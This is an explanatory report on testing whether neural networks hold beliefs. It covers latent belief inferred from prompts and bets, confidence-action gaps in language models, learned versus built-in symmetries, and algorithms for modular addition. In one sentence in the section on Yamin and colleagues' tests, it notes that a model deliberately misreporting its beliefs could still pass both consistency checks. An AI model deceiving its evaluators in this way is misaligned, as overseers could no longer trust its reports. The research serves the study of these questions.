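| 19 | 5% | Gain 19 or lose 1 | 19 false alarms | Yes |

This design separates two reasons a model's decisions might not match its stated probability. If it declines the bet at r = 9 but acts when given a threshold of 10 per cent, the wording has affected its choice. If it declines in all three versions, its degree of belief may be lower than it stated, or it may be applying the instructions badly in general.

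### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder scored predictions mainly with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction ranks correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, whether the researchers predicted decisions from probability reports or probability reports from decisions. The latent belief also explained between 60 and 90 per cent of the variance in these models' answers. Less capable models did much worse, and their chance of a yes rose only weakly and unevenly with z.

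A harder test was to predict decisions in a kind of prompt that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. They replaced the separate α and β for each prompt with one shared pair:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, such as 10 per cent for a bet at 9 to 1. They could then fit the formula to two of the three versions of the decision and predict the third, or to two domains and predict the other. The ranking was still close to perfect for the most capable models, but the less capable models' behaviour was considerably harder to predict from one setting to another.

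GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated cut-offs were close to the thresholds in its instructions, and the three versions gave similar results. Smaller models had different cut-offs for decisions that should have been identical, and often required a higher degree of belief before accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that the smaller models still have degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into numbers and decisions.

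They also checked whether a tester needs all 16 prompts. For each of the 15 answers other than the stated probability, they compared a prediction based on that probability alone with one based on all the other answers. In the best models, the probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave. For example, if guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, all the other answers give 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the ratio is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 per cent. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the full set of answers.

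The result may not apply to other settings, because every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before answering. A capable model may therefore write down an estimated probability and compare it with the threshold, which would make its decisions match its reports even if it behaves differently when it has to answer immediately. The result would still be useful for predicting models that reason in this way.

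The second limitation is that the test doesn't establish which proposition the latent belief is about. All 16 prompts about a patient concern kidney disease, so a single number would predict the model's answers well even if they depended only on how ill the patient seemed in general. A control similar to the "parent of" test would add questions about an unrelated disease and check that the answers require a different number.

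The method also measures beliefs about particular cases, such as an individual patient or player, rather than general propositions. A tester could combine it with the symmetry condition by using many prompts to infer the model's latent belief about "Ann is Ben's sibling", doing the same for "Ben is Ann's sibling", and comparing the two. This would be less sensitive to the wording of any one question than comparing two single answers.

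### Bets that contradict stated probabilities

Other researchers have found large gaps between what models report and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence in up to three ways: asking for a number, sampling many answers and counting how often they agreed, or reading the probability the model assigned to a particular answer.

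In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and were then offered bets at the site's current odds. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the odds imply 90 per cent, it should bet against the event, because by its own estimate the odds are too high. No model chose the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not. Most of the models had correctly handled a similar bet on a fair coin.

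A model might reasonably change its estimate after seeing the market price, which is new information, but this can't fully explain the results. A model that settles on any estimate between 70 and 90 per cent should still bet against the event, only with less money. The models may have bet on whichever outcome they considered more likely and ignored the price. The coin test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

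In the second experiment, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. Pal and colleagues checked whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower, without assuming a confidence level below which they should search. Models generally did search more often, but the relationship was moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In the third experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong. The models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, but this relationship was also moderate.

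*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models often expressed their uncertainty accurately but failed to act on it, even when errors carried severe penalties. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), however, larger bets were more often right. Models bet fictional coins on whether another model would answer a question correctly. They were right about 99 per cent of the time when they staked at least 40,000 coins and about 74 per cent when they staked fewer than 1,000.

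### Information missing from the stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't require knowing a model's goals. If the probability a model states were its full belief, its decisions wouldn't help anyone who already knew that probability to predict the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only half of them. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed patients and 20 per cent of the others turn out to have it, the decisions contained information that the stated probability left out.

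The researchers also checked whether a model's decisions moved in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose. They ran both tests on GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks with 200 patients each. The models gave the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained additional information about the patient's condition, though often only a little. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, but the DeepSeek R1 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15 per cent. Decisions rose clearly with the stated probability in nine combinations, were compatible with a weaker version of this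 requirement in six, and violated it in one.

Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests is equivalent to behaving like some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs. They also explain why one test isn't enough. A model that reports random probabilities and makes random decisions passes the first, because its decisions contain no information. The constant network passes the symmetry test in a similar way. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could still pass both tests.

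### Whether these findings conflict

The tests would give different results for a model that always acts as if an event were half as likely as it reports. If it reports 60 per cent, it acts on 30 per cent, so it declines a bet at 2 to 1, which is worth taking only above 33.3 per cent. Its bets would often contradict its stated probabilities, so it would do badly in Pal and colleagues' market experiment. But it would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its decisions depend only on the number it reports and rise with that number. It would also do well on Smolin and Wilder's main measure, since one latent belief would rank its answers correctly and the separate α for each prompt would absorb most of the error.

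A model's stated probabilities should also be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. This is a separate requirement, because the model in the example could satisfy or violate these laws without any change in the link between its reports and its actions. For instance, a model's probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of its probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. Yamin and colleagues tested a rule of this kind and found that language models made much larger errors than a simple statistical model. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

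In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) examine how models' probabilities change as new evidence arrives. They conclude that models do not consistently follow Bayes' theorem, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. A single number could still predict a model's answers about a fixed set of evidence. When the evidence changes, that number could move too far or not far enough, and the model could still act on its new value. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's probability judgments break the same rules, and few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

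The studies seem to disagree about capable models. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence increased with capability. Pal and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, averaging 0.51, between consistency and task performance, and some strong models were less consistent than much smaller ones. Their tool and challenge experiments tested only whether behaviour rose or fell with confidence, so they can't be dismissed for requiring exact numbers.

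The difference may come from the models, since Pal and colleagues tested an older generation. It may also come from how they measured confidence, since some of their questions required an immediate true or false, whereas Smolin and Wilder always let the model reason first. In Pal and colleagues' own results, consistency depended on the method. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, confidence scored 0.61 when measured by repeated sampling, 0.47 when measured by answer probabilities and 0.36 when the models stated it directly. Asking the models to add their confidence to each answer improved consistency by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling. Running both sets of experiments on the same models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

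### Beliefs of a model and beliefs in one conversation

A language model's weights stay the same across conversations, but its answers also depend on the text already in the conversation. That text includes the model's own reasoning, which can differ because of random sampling. Two conversations that start with the same question can therefore lead to different answers, and it isn't obvious which answer shows what the model believes.

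Smolin and Wilder measured the effect with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 answers per case and 750 per model in each domain.

On average, about half of the variation in the answers to one case was due to which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, this would be true if answers averaged 10 per cent after one piece of reasoning and 30 per cent after another, and individual answers typically differed from their own group's average by 10 percentage points. The variance between the two groups would then equal the variance within them, so the reasoning would account for half of the total. The result comes from only two models, neither of them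 the most capable in the study, so the share could be quite different for others.

The reasoning affected decisions as well as stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, but answers that followed different reasoning were generally still predictive to some extent. The model's weights seem to determine roughly what it will conclude about a case, and the reasoning in a particular conversation then shifts that conclusion.

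*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds a similar difference in how well models follow the laws of probability. When a model gave its probabilities in separate conversations, they often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Stronger models mostly followed the rules when they gave the probabilities within one conversation. One likely reason is that a model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, so it can adjust later answers to fit them. But models can be inconsistent even within a conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* describes models whose probabilities drifted at first when they answered the same question repeatedly.

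Suppose a tester checks symmetry by asking whether Ben is Ann's sibling after the model has said, in the same conversation, that Ann is Ben's. The first answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to apply the rule to it. Berglund and colleagues found that models could do this even when they failed to reverse facts from memory. Asking the two questions in separate conversations tests whether the model's stored information conforms to the proposition.

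Answers also vary randomly between separate conversations, even when the names are in the same order. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 for one order and 0.6 for the other, the tester should ask each question several times to measure this variation. The answers are evidence against symmetry only if the difference between the two averages is large compared with this variation.

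## Beliefs in the weights and beliefs in the architecture

A network's answers about siblings can be symmetric because of the weights it learned in training, or because its architecture makes them symmetric whatever the weights are. Symmetry is a learned belief in the first case and a built-in belief in the second. (The post behind the sibling example calls these a "free belief" and a "hinge belief".) Further training can remove a learned belief but not a built-in one, and a learned belief may hold only for inputs similar to the training data. Running the finished network on pairs of faces is often not enough to tell which kind of belief it has.

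### Two networks that can compute the same function

In the small network used so far, s(x, y) = xᵀAy + b, training sets every entry of A separately. The post compares it with a second network:

s(x, y) = xᵀ((U + Uᵀ)/2)y + b

Here U is upper-triangular, so its entries below the diagonal are zero. Adding Uᵀ copies the entries above the diagonal to their mirror-image positions below it, so the matrix between x and y is symmetric for every U. With two pixels, for example, U₁₁ = U₂₂ = 1 and U₁₂ = 3 give a matrix with rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). Training can change the 3 to any other number, but the two off-diagonal entries will still be equal.

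The second network needs only about half the table of weights, because its formula determines the rest. A photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has n = 4,096 brightness values, so the first network has n² + 1 = 16,777,217 weights and the second has n(n + 1)/2 + 1 = 8,390,657. The difference, 8,386,560, is the number of independent entries in K, the order-dependent part of A that determines the gap 2xᵀKy.

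If the first network learns an exactly symmetric A, the second can compute the same function by setting U_ii = A_ii on the diagonal and U_ij = 2A_ij above it. The two networks then give the same score to every pair of images, even pairs of visual static, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But if swapping the images in even one pair changes a network's score by more than a rounding error, symmetry isn't built into that network.

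### How training removes asymmetry

What follows is a derivation made here, not a published result. Suppose each training step shows the first network a pair of photographs in both orders with the same label t. Let s and p be the score and probability for (x, y), and s′ and p′ those for (y, x). By the update rule for the small network, the step adds η(t − p)xyᵀ + η(t − p′)yxᵀ to A, where xyᵀ is the table with entries xᵢyⱼ. The antisymmetric part of this change is the change in K:

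ΔK = −(η/2)(p − p′)(xyᵀ − yxᵀ)

The label t has cancelled, so the correction is the same for siblings and strangers.

Let ‖K‖² be the sum of the squares of K's entries. For small η, the step changes it by approximately

−η(p − p′)(s − s′)

The higher score always gives the higher probability, so the two differences have the same sign or are both zero. The size of K therefore never increases. The same is true for any other convex loss, because its slope never decreases as the score rises, and the difference between the two slopes replaces p − p′. But if the steps are too large, K can overshoot zero and grow in size. With the cross-entropy loss and one pair per step, it can't grow as long as η is at most 8/(‖x‖²‖y‖² − (x · y)²).

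The two-pixel example from the start of the report had A₁₂ = 2 and A₂₁ = 1, which gave probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50 in the two orders. A step with η = 1 raises the entries to 2.27 and 1.50 if the two people are siblings, and lowers them to 1.27 and 0.50 if they are strangers. In both cases the difference between the entries falls from 1 to 0.77.

The correction is weak when the network is confident, because p and p′ can both be close to 1 even if the scores differ a lot. The derivation also assumes that both orders appear in the same step. If they appear in separate steps, one of them can temporarily increase K.

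Training also corrects K only in certain directions, where a direction is a pattern of changes to K's entries. Each pair of training photographs changes K in just one direction, xyᵀ − yxᵀ. With 1,000 training faces there are at most 499,500 pairs, so training corrects K in at most that many of its 8,386,560 independent directions, or about 6 per cent. In all the others, K keeps its starting values, which are usually small random numbers.

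Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it also shrinks K in the untouched directions. If it removes 0.01 per cent of each weight per step, the untouched part of K falls to about 0.005 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps.

What remains of K may have little or no effect on faces, but it will usually have a detectable effect on static. A tester can therefore use static to show that a belief is learned, even though violations on static don't count against the belief.

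### Larger networks

The derivation assumes that the score is a linear function of the weights, which isn't true of networks with several layers. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) studies such networks under data augmentation, which means including every transformed copy of each input in the training data. For siblings, this means adding the swapped pairs. Under certain conditions on the architecture and loss, a network whose weights start exactly symmetric stays symmetric throughout training. But a network that starts close to symmetry may move away from it.

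Nordenfors and Flinth prove that a penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights can prevent this, because a strong enough penalty makes that part shrink exponentially. They tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits, where the symmetry was that turning an image by 90 degrees shouldn't change the answer. The networks started with symmetric weights plus random noise. At a penalty strength of 1, networks trained on rotated copies of the images stayed close to exact symmetry, while networks trained without them drifted considerably. At a strength of 0.0001, even the networks trained on rotated copies drifted away.

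Formulas like xᵀAy also appear inside transformers, the architecture of most language models, where they determine how much the processing of one word draws on another. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, split the matrix A in such formulas into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and compared their sizes. The symmetric part was relatively larger in models that fill in missing words from the text on both sides, such as BERT, than in models that predict the next word. Matrices that were exactly symmetric at the start of training lost some of their symmetry but ended up more symmetric than those that started with random values. This symmetry concerns how the models process words and is not a belief about families, but it shows that training can make such a matrix partly but not exactly symmetric.

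### Redrawing the weights

A tester who can't read a network's weights may still be able to ask its developer to reset or retrain a copy. The simplest test is to replace all the copy's weights with random numbers and swap the photographs again. The belief survives only if it is built into the architecture, because then it holds for any weights.

For the small network, one redraw is enough. With x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the gap is A₁₂ − A₂₁, which is almost never zero when the two entries are drawn independently from a continuous range. The second network gives a gap of zero every time, and so does the face-comparison baseline, even if its encoder is random.

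Larger networks need more care because a network with random weights can pass the swap test merely by giving nearly constant answers. The tester should redraw the weights several times from a range that makes the scores vary, and measure the gap relative to the spread of scores, as before.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and by the black-box definition a network believes this if its predicted energy doesn't change either. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined PET, a network that predicts the behaviour of atoms and whose architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry. Before training, the component of its outputs that doesn't change under rotation was already much larger than the others. For one output, a component of the stress, the symmetry error was lower before training than after it, because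 the initial predictions were close to zero. A tester looking only at the size of this error might have mistaken the vacuous pass for a symmetry built into the architecture.

### Training on a contradiction

The second test is to train a copy of the network on false labels, with (x, y) marked as siblings and (y, x) as not siblings. The first network can learn this by raising A₁₂ and lowering A₂₁, or by making similar changes to a larger table. (The exception is when one image is just a brighter version of the other, because then the order makes no difference for any A.)

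The second network has to give both orders the same probability p. Its total loss on the two examples is

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. It therefore settles at one half for both orders, with an average loss of about 0.69 per example, and further training doesn't help. If the "siblings" version appears three times as often as the other, it settles at 0.75 for both orders.

A network might also fail to learn the contradiction because it is too small or was trained too briefly. To check this, the tester can train another copy on labels that are false but consistent, such as "siblings" in both orders for two strangers. If this copy learns its labels but the copy trained on contradictory labels settles at one half, the belief is very likely built into the architecture.

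### Designs between the two networks

A developer can make any network symmetric by running it on both orders and averaging the scores. For the first network, this gives

(s(x, y) + s(y, x))/2 = xᵀ((A + Aᵀ)/2)y + b

so K no longer affects the result. The asymmetry is still in the weights, but the system as a whole has a built-in belief, at the cost of running the network twice.

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared averaging with data augmentation on an artificial task. The inputs were points in a ring, and the correct labels repeated n times around the circle. One network averaged its scores over n rotated copies of each point. Another saw the same copies in training but received only one at test time, and it couldn't reach the target accuracy in cases where the first network did. When Adly also averaged the second network's scores at test time, the results were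 identical to the first network's at every stage of training. This was expected, because the two systems were then doing the same computation, but it shows that the averaging made the difference.

With a shared encoder, symmetry is built in if the comparison stage is symmetric, as in the face-comparison baseline and the network of Huang and colleagues. If the comparison stage has to learn symmetry, it has much less to learn than it would from raw pixels. Suppose the encoder reduces each face to 512 numbers and the comparison stage applies the small network's formula to them. K then has only 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 independent directions, and 1,000 faces can provide more than enough pairs to cover them all.

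Training on swapped copies produces a learned belief. One extra copy of each pair covers every swap, but an object can be rotated in infinitely many ways. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that a carefully chosen finite set of rotations is enough to make some models exactly symmetric. With random rotations, the remaining error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

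The table shows how the two tests classify these designs, assuming that all the weights are redrawn and that the averaged network is also averaged during contradiction training.

| Design | Symmetric after a redraw | Can learn the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First network, trained on swapped copies | No | Yes |
| Shared encoder, comparison stage learns symmetry | No | Yes |
| Shared encoder, symmetric comparison | Yes | No |
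| First network, averaged over both orders | Yes | No |
| Second network | Yes | No |

An architecture can also enforce part of a symmetry. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) describes layers that take d numbers arranged in a circle and respect shifts by multiples of d/k places. These layers have d²/k weights. With d = 64, a layer with no built-in symmetry has 4,096 weights, one that respects shifts by multiples of 16 places has 1,024, and one that respects every shift has 64. A network built from the 1,024-weight layers would have to learn the remaining shifts from data.

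### Inexact built-in symmetries and accurate learned ones

Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Researchers have long regarded them as having a built-in belief that moving an object doesn't change what it is. In practice their outputs match this belief only approximately, partly because many of these networks shrink the image by keeping only every second value. A row of pixels 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, but the same row shifted by one pixel is 0, 1, 0, 1 and becomes 0, 0. This loss of fine detail is an example of aliasing, and it can change a network's output when an image moves slightly.

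Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how quickly the outputs of 410 image classifiers changed as an image began to shift. (Equivariance means that a change to the input produces a matching change in the output, or no change where none is appropriate.) Among models with similar accuracy, they found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and designs without built-in shift symmetry, including vision transformers. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced equivariance error more than an architectural change intended to prevent aliasing.

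Gruver and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14 per cent of the test images, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 per cent for six designs with built-in rotation symmetry. However, the classifiers, including the convolutional networks, were less symmetric on new images than on training images, and even less so on unfamiliar medical images. The convolutional architecture therefore gave no clear advantage on unusual inputs.

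Other architectures do enforce their symmetries up to rounding error. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) used only the outputs of 64 trained networks to test them. The networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and one test compared the predictions before and after rotating the atoms. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry had only rounding errors, while those that learned the symmetry from rotated copies had larger errors, as the derivation for the small network would suggest.

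Some of these architectures enforce symmetry under rotation but not under reflection. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested this with a crystal in which reflection symmetry forces one component of the stress to be zero and rotation symmetry forces two others to be zero. The other two serve as controls, because if the network gets only the first wrong, the error is specific to reflection.

A learned symmetry can be inexact without adding much to a network's overall error. For PET's predictions, Domina and colleagues found that the median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress.

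Whether a learned symmetry extends beyond the training data can also depend on the architecture. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise three-dimensional objects that had been moved, rotated or resized by limited amounts, then tested them on larger changes. Transformers stayed largely consistent, but DeepSets, a simpler architecture, did little better than guessing on objects moved further than in training. Neither architecture has these symmetries built in, so an architecture can make a belief easier to learn without forcing the network to hold it.

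### Whether built-in beliefs reduce capability

The post includes a guess that replacing learned beliefs with built-in ones would make AI systems safer but less capable. The claim about capability makes sense if a built-in belief is false. For example, the second network would judge "x is a parent of y" poorly because it gives the same verdict when x and y are swapped. If every parent-child pair is tested in both orders, exactly half of its verdicts are wrong.

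*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives lower bounds of this kind for classification errors. One of its examples is a network that ignores rotation when recognising digits. The assumption that rotation doesn't matter is correct for a 0, which looks the same upside down, but incorrect for a 6, which turns into a 9. An upside-down 4 is an image the network would not normally see, a case the researchers call "extrinsic". *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that such assumptions may even help a network learn. In Adly's experiment, averaging over the wrong rotations gave worse results than not averaging.

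There is good evidence against the guess when the built-in belief is true. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how colliding objects move. Those with built-in symmetry under movement, rotation and reflection had lower errors than ordinary transformers at every computing budget tested, over a thousandfold range. They also learned more from limited data, although ordinary transformers could largely catch up if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the data. Brehmer and colleagues measured budgets in theoretical arithmetic operations, but note that two models with the same budget could differ tenfold in actual training time.

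Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was larger for architectures with more built-in symmetry, so the advantage of these architectures grew with scale. In an invented example, a thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the error by a factor of about 4 if γ were 0.2 and about 8 if γ were 0.3. Penalising asymmetric outputs during training didn't give the same benefit.

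Other results favour learned symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that large versions of PET matched the accuracy and speed of leading networks with built-in symmetry. They needed more passes through the training data, but each pass took less computation. These results may differ from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's because of the architectures. PET is a transformer, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a different design after finding ordinary transformers unstable on their task. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, also dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2.

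*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares two versions of the same architecture, one with built-in symmetry and one trained with data augmentation. The built-in version improved faster as the data increased, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce.

A true built-in belief can improve a network's accuracy, although the extra computation and the restrictions on the architecture may outweigh the benefit. These studies therefore don't support a general rule that built-in beliefs make networks less capable. They mostly concern geometry and physics, where the symmetries are known in advance, so they provide little evidence about built-in beliefs in general-purpose language models.

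### Whether built-in beliefs improve safety

An exact built-in belief holds even on inputs that nobody thought to test. If immigration officers used the second network to check whether two people were siblings, the order of the photographs could not change the result for any applicant. If the network had learned this belief instead, the developer would have to check it using samples, searches or a proof about the trained weights.

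Small violations of a symmetry can also accumulate. Hänseroth and Dreßler explain that if a network predicts a stress that symmetry forbids, a simulation can slowly distort the angles between a crystal's sides. The average error on a fixed test set can hide this problem.

But a guarantee covers only the proposition the designer built in. The face-comparison baseline, for example, is always symmetric but poor at recognising siblings. A false built-in belief is also harder to correct, because more training data won't remove it, so the developer has to change the architecture.

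A designer must also be able to state the belief as a constraint on the computation. This is easy for symmetry, but nobody has an equivalent of U + Uᵀ for a requirement such as never misleading the user. The guess about safety is therefore plausible for true propositions that have a precise mathematical form. The studies above measured only accuracy and consistency, so they don't show whether the guess holds for safety more broadly.

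### Turning learned beliefs into built-in ones

The post also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to find regularities in a trained network's weights and move them into the architecture without changing what the network computes. For the small network, the developer can replace A with (A + Aᵀ)/2 and store only its upper half. If A was exactly symmetric, all the scores stay the same. Otherwise, the two scores in each pair are replaced by their average, so 0.1 and −0.1 both become 0.

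Averaging over both orders does the same for a network of any size, and it doesn't require understanding the weights. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that averaging the stress over a crystal and its mirror image restores exact symmetry but doubles the computation. Averaging doesn't necessarily provide the other advantages of built-in symmetry, though. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged an ordinary network's predictions over rotated copies, the error fell by a constant factor, but γ stayed the same.

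A developer can also convert the belief during training. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a method that starts with an unconstrained network and gradually reduces the asymmetric part of the computation to zero. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) instead describes a penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights, which for the small network would be a penalty on K. The penalty makes the network more symmetric but doesn't by itself guarantee exact symmetry.

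Looking inside a network can make the conversion more targeted. Domina and colleagues measured PET's internal activity and used the results to adjust the weights of its final stage after training, which reduced its symmetry errors. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that their transformers had learned to compare points in nearly the same way however an object was rotated. These comparisons have the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, and rotation never changes them if B is a multiple of the identity matrix. A developer could therefore build in this part of the symmetry by restricting B to such multiples.

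In both studies the researchers already knew which symmetry to look for. The hope in the post is more ambitious because it includes finding beliefs that nobody had thought to test for. Some known beliefs also have no simple conversion. Transitivity involves the scores of three pairs, so averaging over the two orders of one pair doesn't enforce it. A designer could enforce it by having the network assign each face to a family and answer yes whenever two families match, but that network would also wrongly classify each person as their own sibling.

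## How the belief is computed and how firmly it is held

Two networks can both learn that a + b = b + a and still compute their answers differently. Redrawing the weights or training on a contradiction would show that both beliefs are learned, but not how each network computes its answers or how easily each belief would change. Addition is a convenient first example because the proposition is simple and a tester can try every input.

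### Two algorithms for addition

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which counting returns to 0 after 58. A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 59, so 10 + 3 = 1. Each network took in two numbers, scored each of the 59 possible answers, and chose the one with the highest score. The two networks that the paper examines most closely were correct on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so swapping the two numbers never changed their answers.

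Both networks had learned to represent each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, as on a clock, and other values of k arrange them differently. The networks differed in how they combined the two points.

One network used the Clock algorithm, already known from earlier work, which adds the two angles. For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network has the points' coordinates rather than their angles, so it needs to multiply:

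cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The score for an answer c is then cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The other network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, and that of 6 and 7 is at 195°, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza.

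To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle θ, which gives the same result for both ends of a line. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is roughly cos 2θ. The score for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on a clock face. The algorithm can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10, because both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

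### How symmetrically a network uses its inputs

Zhong and colleagues defined a measure called gradient symmetricity to tell the algorithms apart automatically. For a given sum of a and b and a possible answer c, they calculated two gradients, which describe how the score for c responds to small changes in the point for a and in the point for b. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random cases. It was 99.37 per cent for the Pizza network and 33.36 per cent for the Clock network.

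Exchanging a and b in the Clock formula leaves every score exactly the same, so the low figure doesn't mean that the Clock network is less committed to a + b = b + a. The measure compares the effect of nudging a with the effect of nudging b within a single sum. In the Pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so a nudge has the same effect whichever number it is applied to. In the Clock algorithm the effect of nudging either number depends on the other. The sibling network behaves in the same way. If A is symmetric, swapping the photographs never changes the score xᵀAy, but the gradient is Ay for the first photograph and Ax for the second, and these usually differ.

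A second measure, distance irrelevance, needs only the outputs. It takes the correct answer's score for every pair of numbers and measures how much of the variation in those scores remains among pairs with the same difference a − b. The result is near 0 if the difference explains almost all the variation and near 1 if it explains almost none. The Pizza network's scores for correct answers depend on the difference, because of the extra factor in its formula, and its result was 0.17. The Clock network's was 0.85. A tester can therefore distinguish these networks without looking inside them by reading all 59 scores, but not by seeing only the chosen answers.

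The two networks had slightly different architectures. Both were transformers, which normally use attention to calculate how much weight to give the information from each input. The Clock network did this, but the Pizza network gave both numbers constant weights. The Clock algorithm needs to multiply quantities that depend on the inputs, and attention provides a way to do that. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values.

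Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. Those with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock, probably because extra width strengthens the other parts of the network more than attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

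A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how different the two algorithms are. It argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, one group of units might narrow the answer down to roughly every fourth number. Other groups narrow it down to numbers with different spacings, and the correct answer is the number that fits them all. So whether two networks add in the same way depends on how detailed the description is.

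### Two networks that draw the same skull

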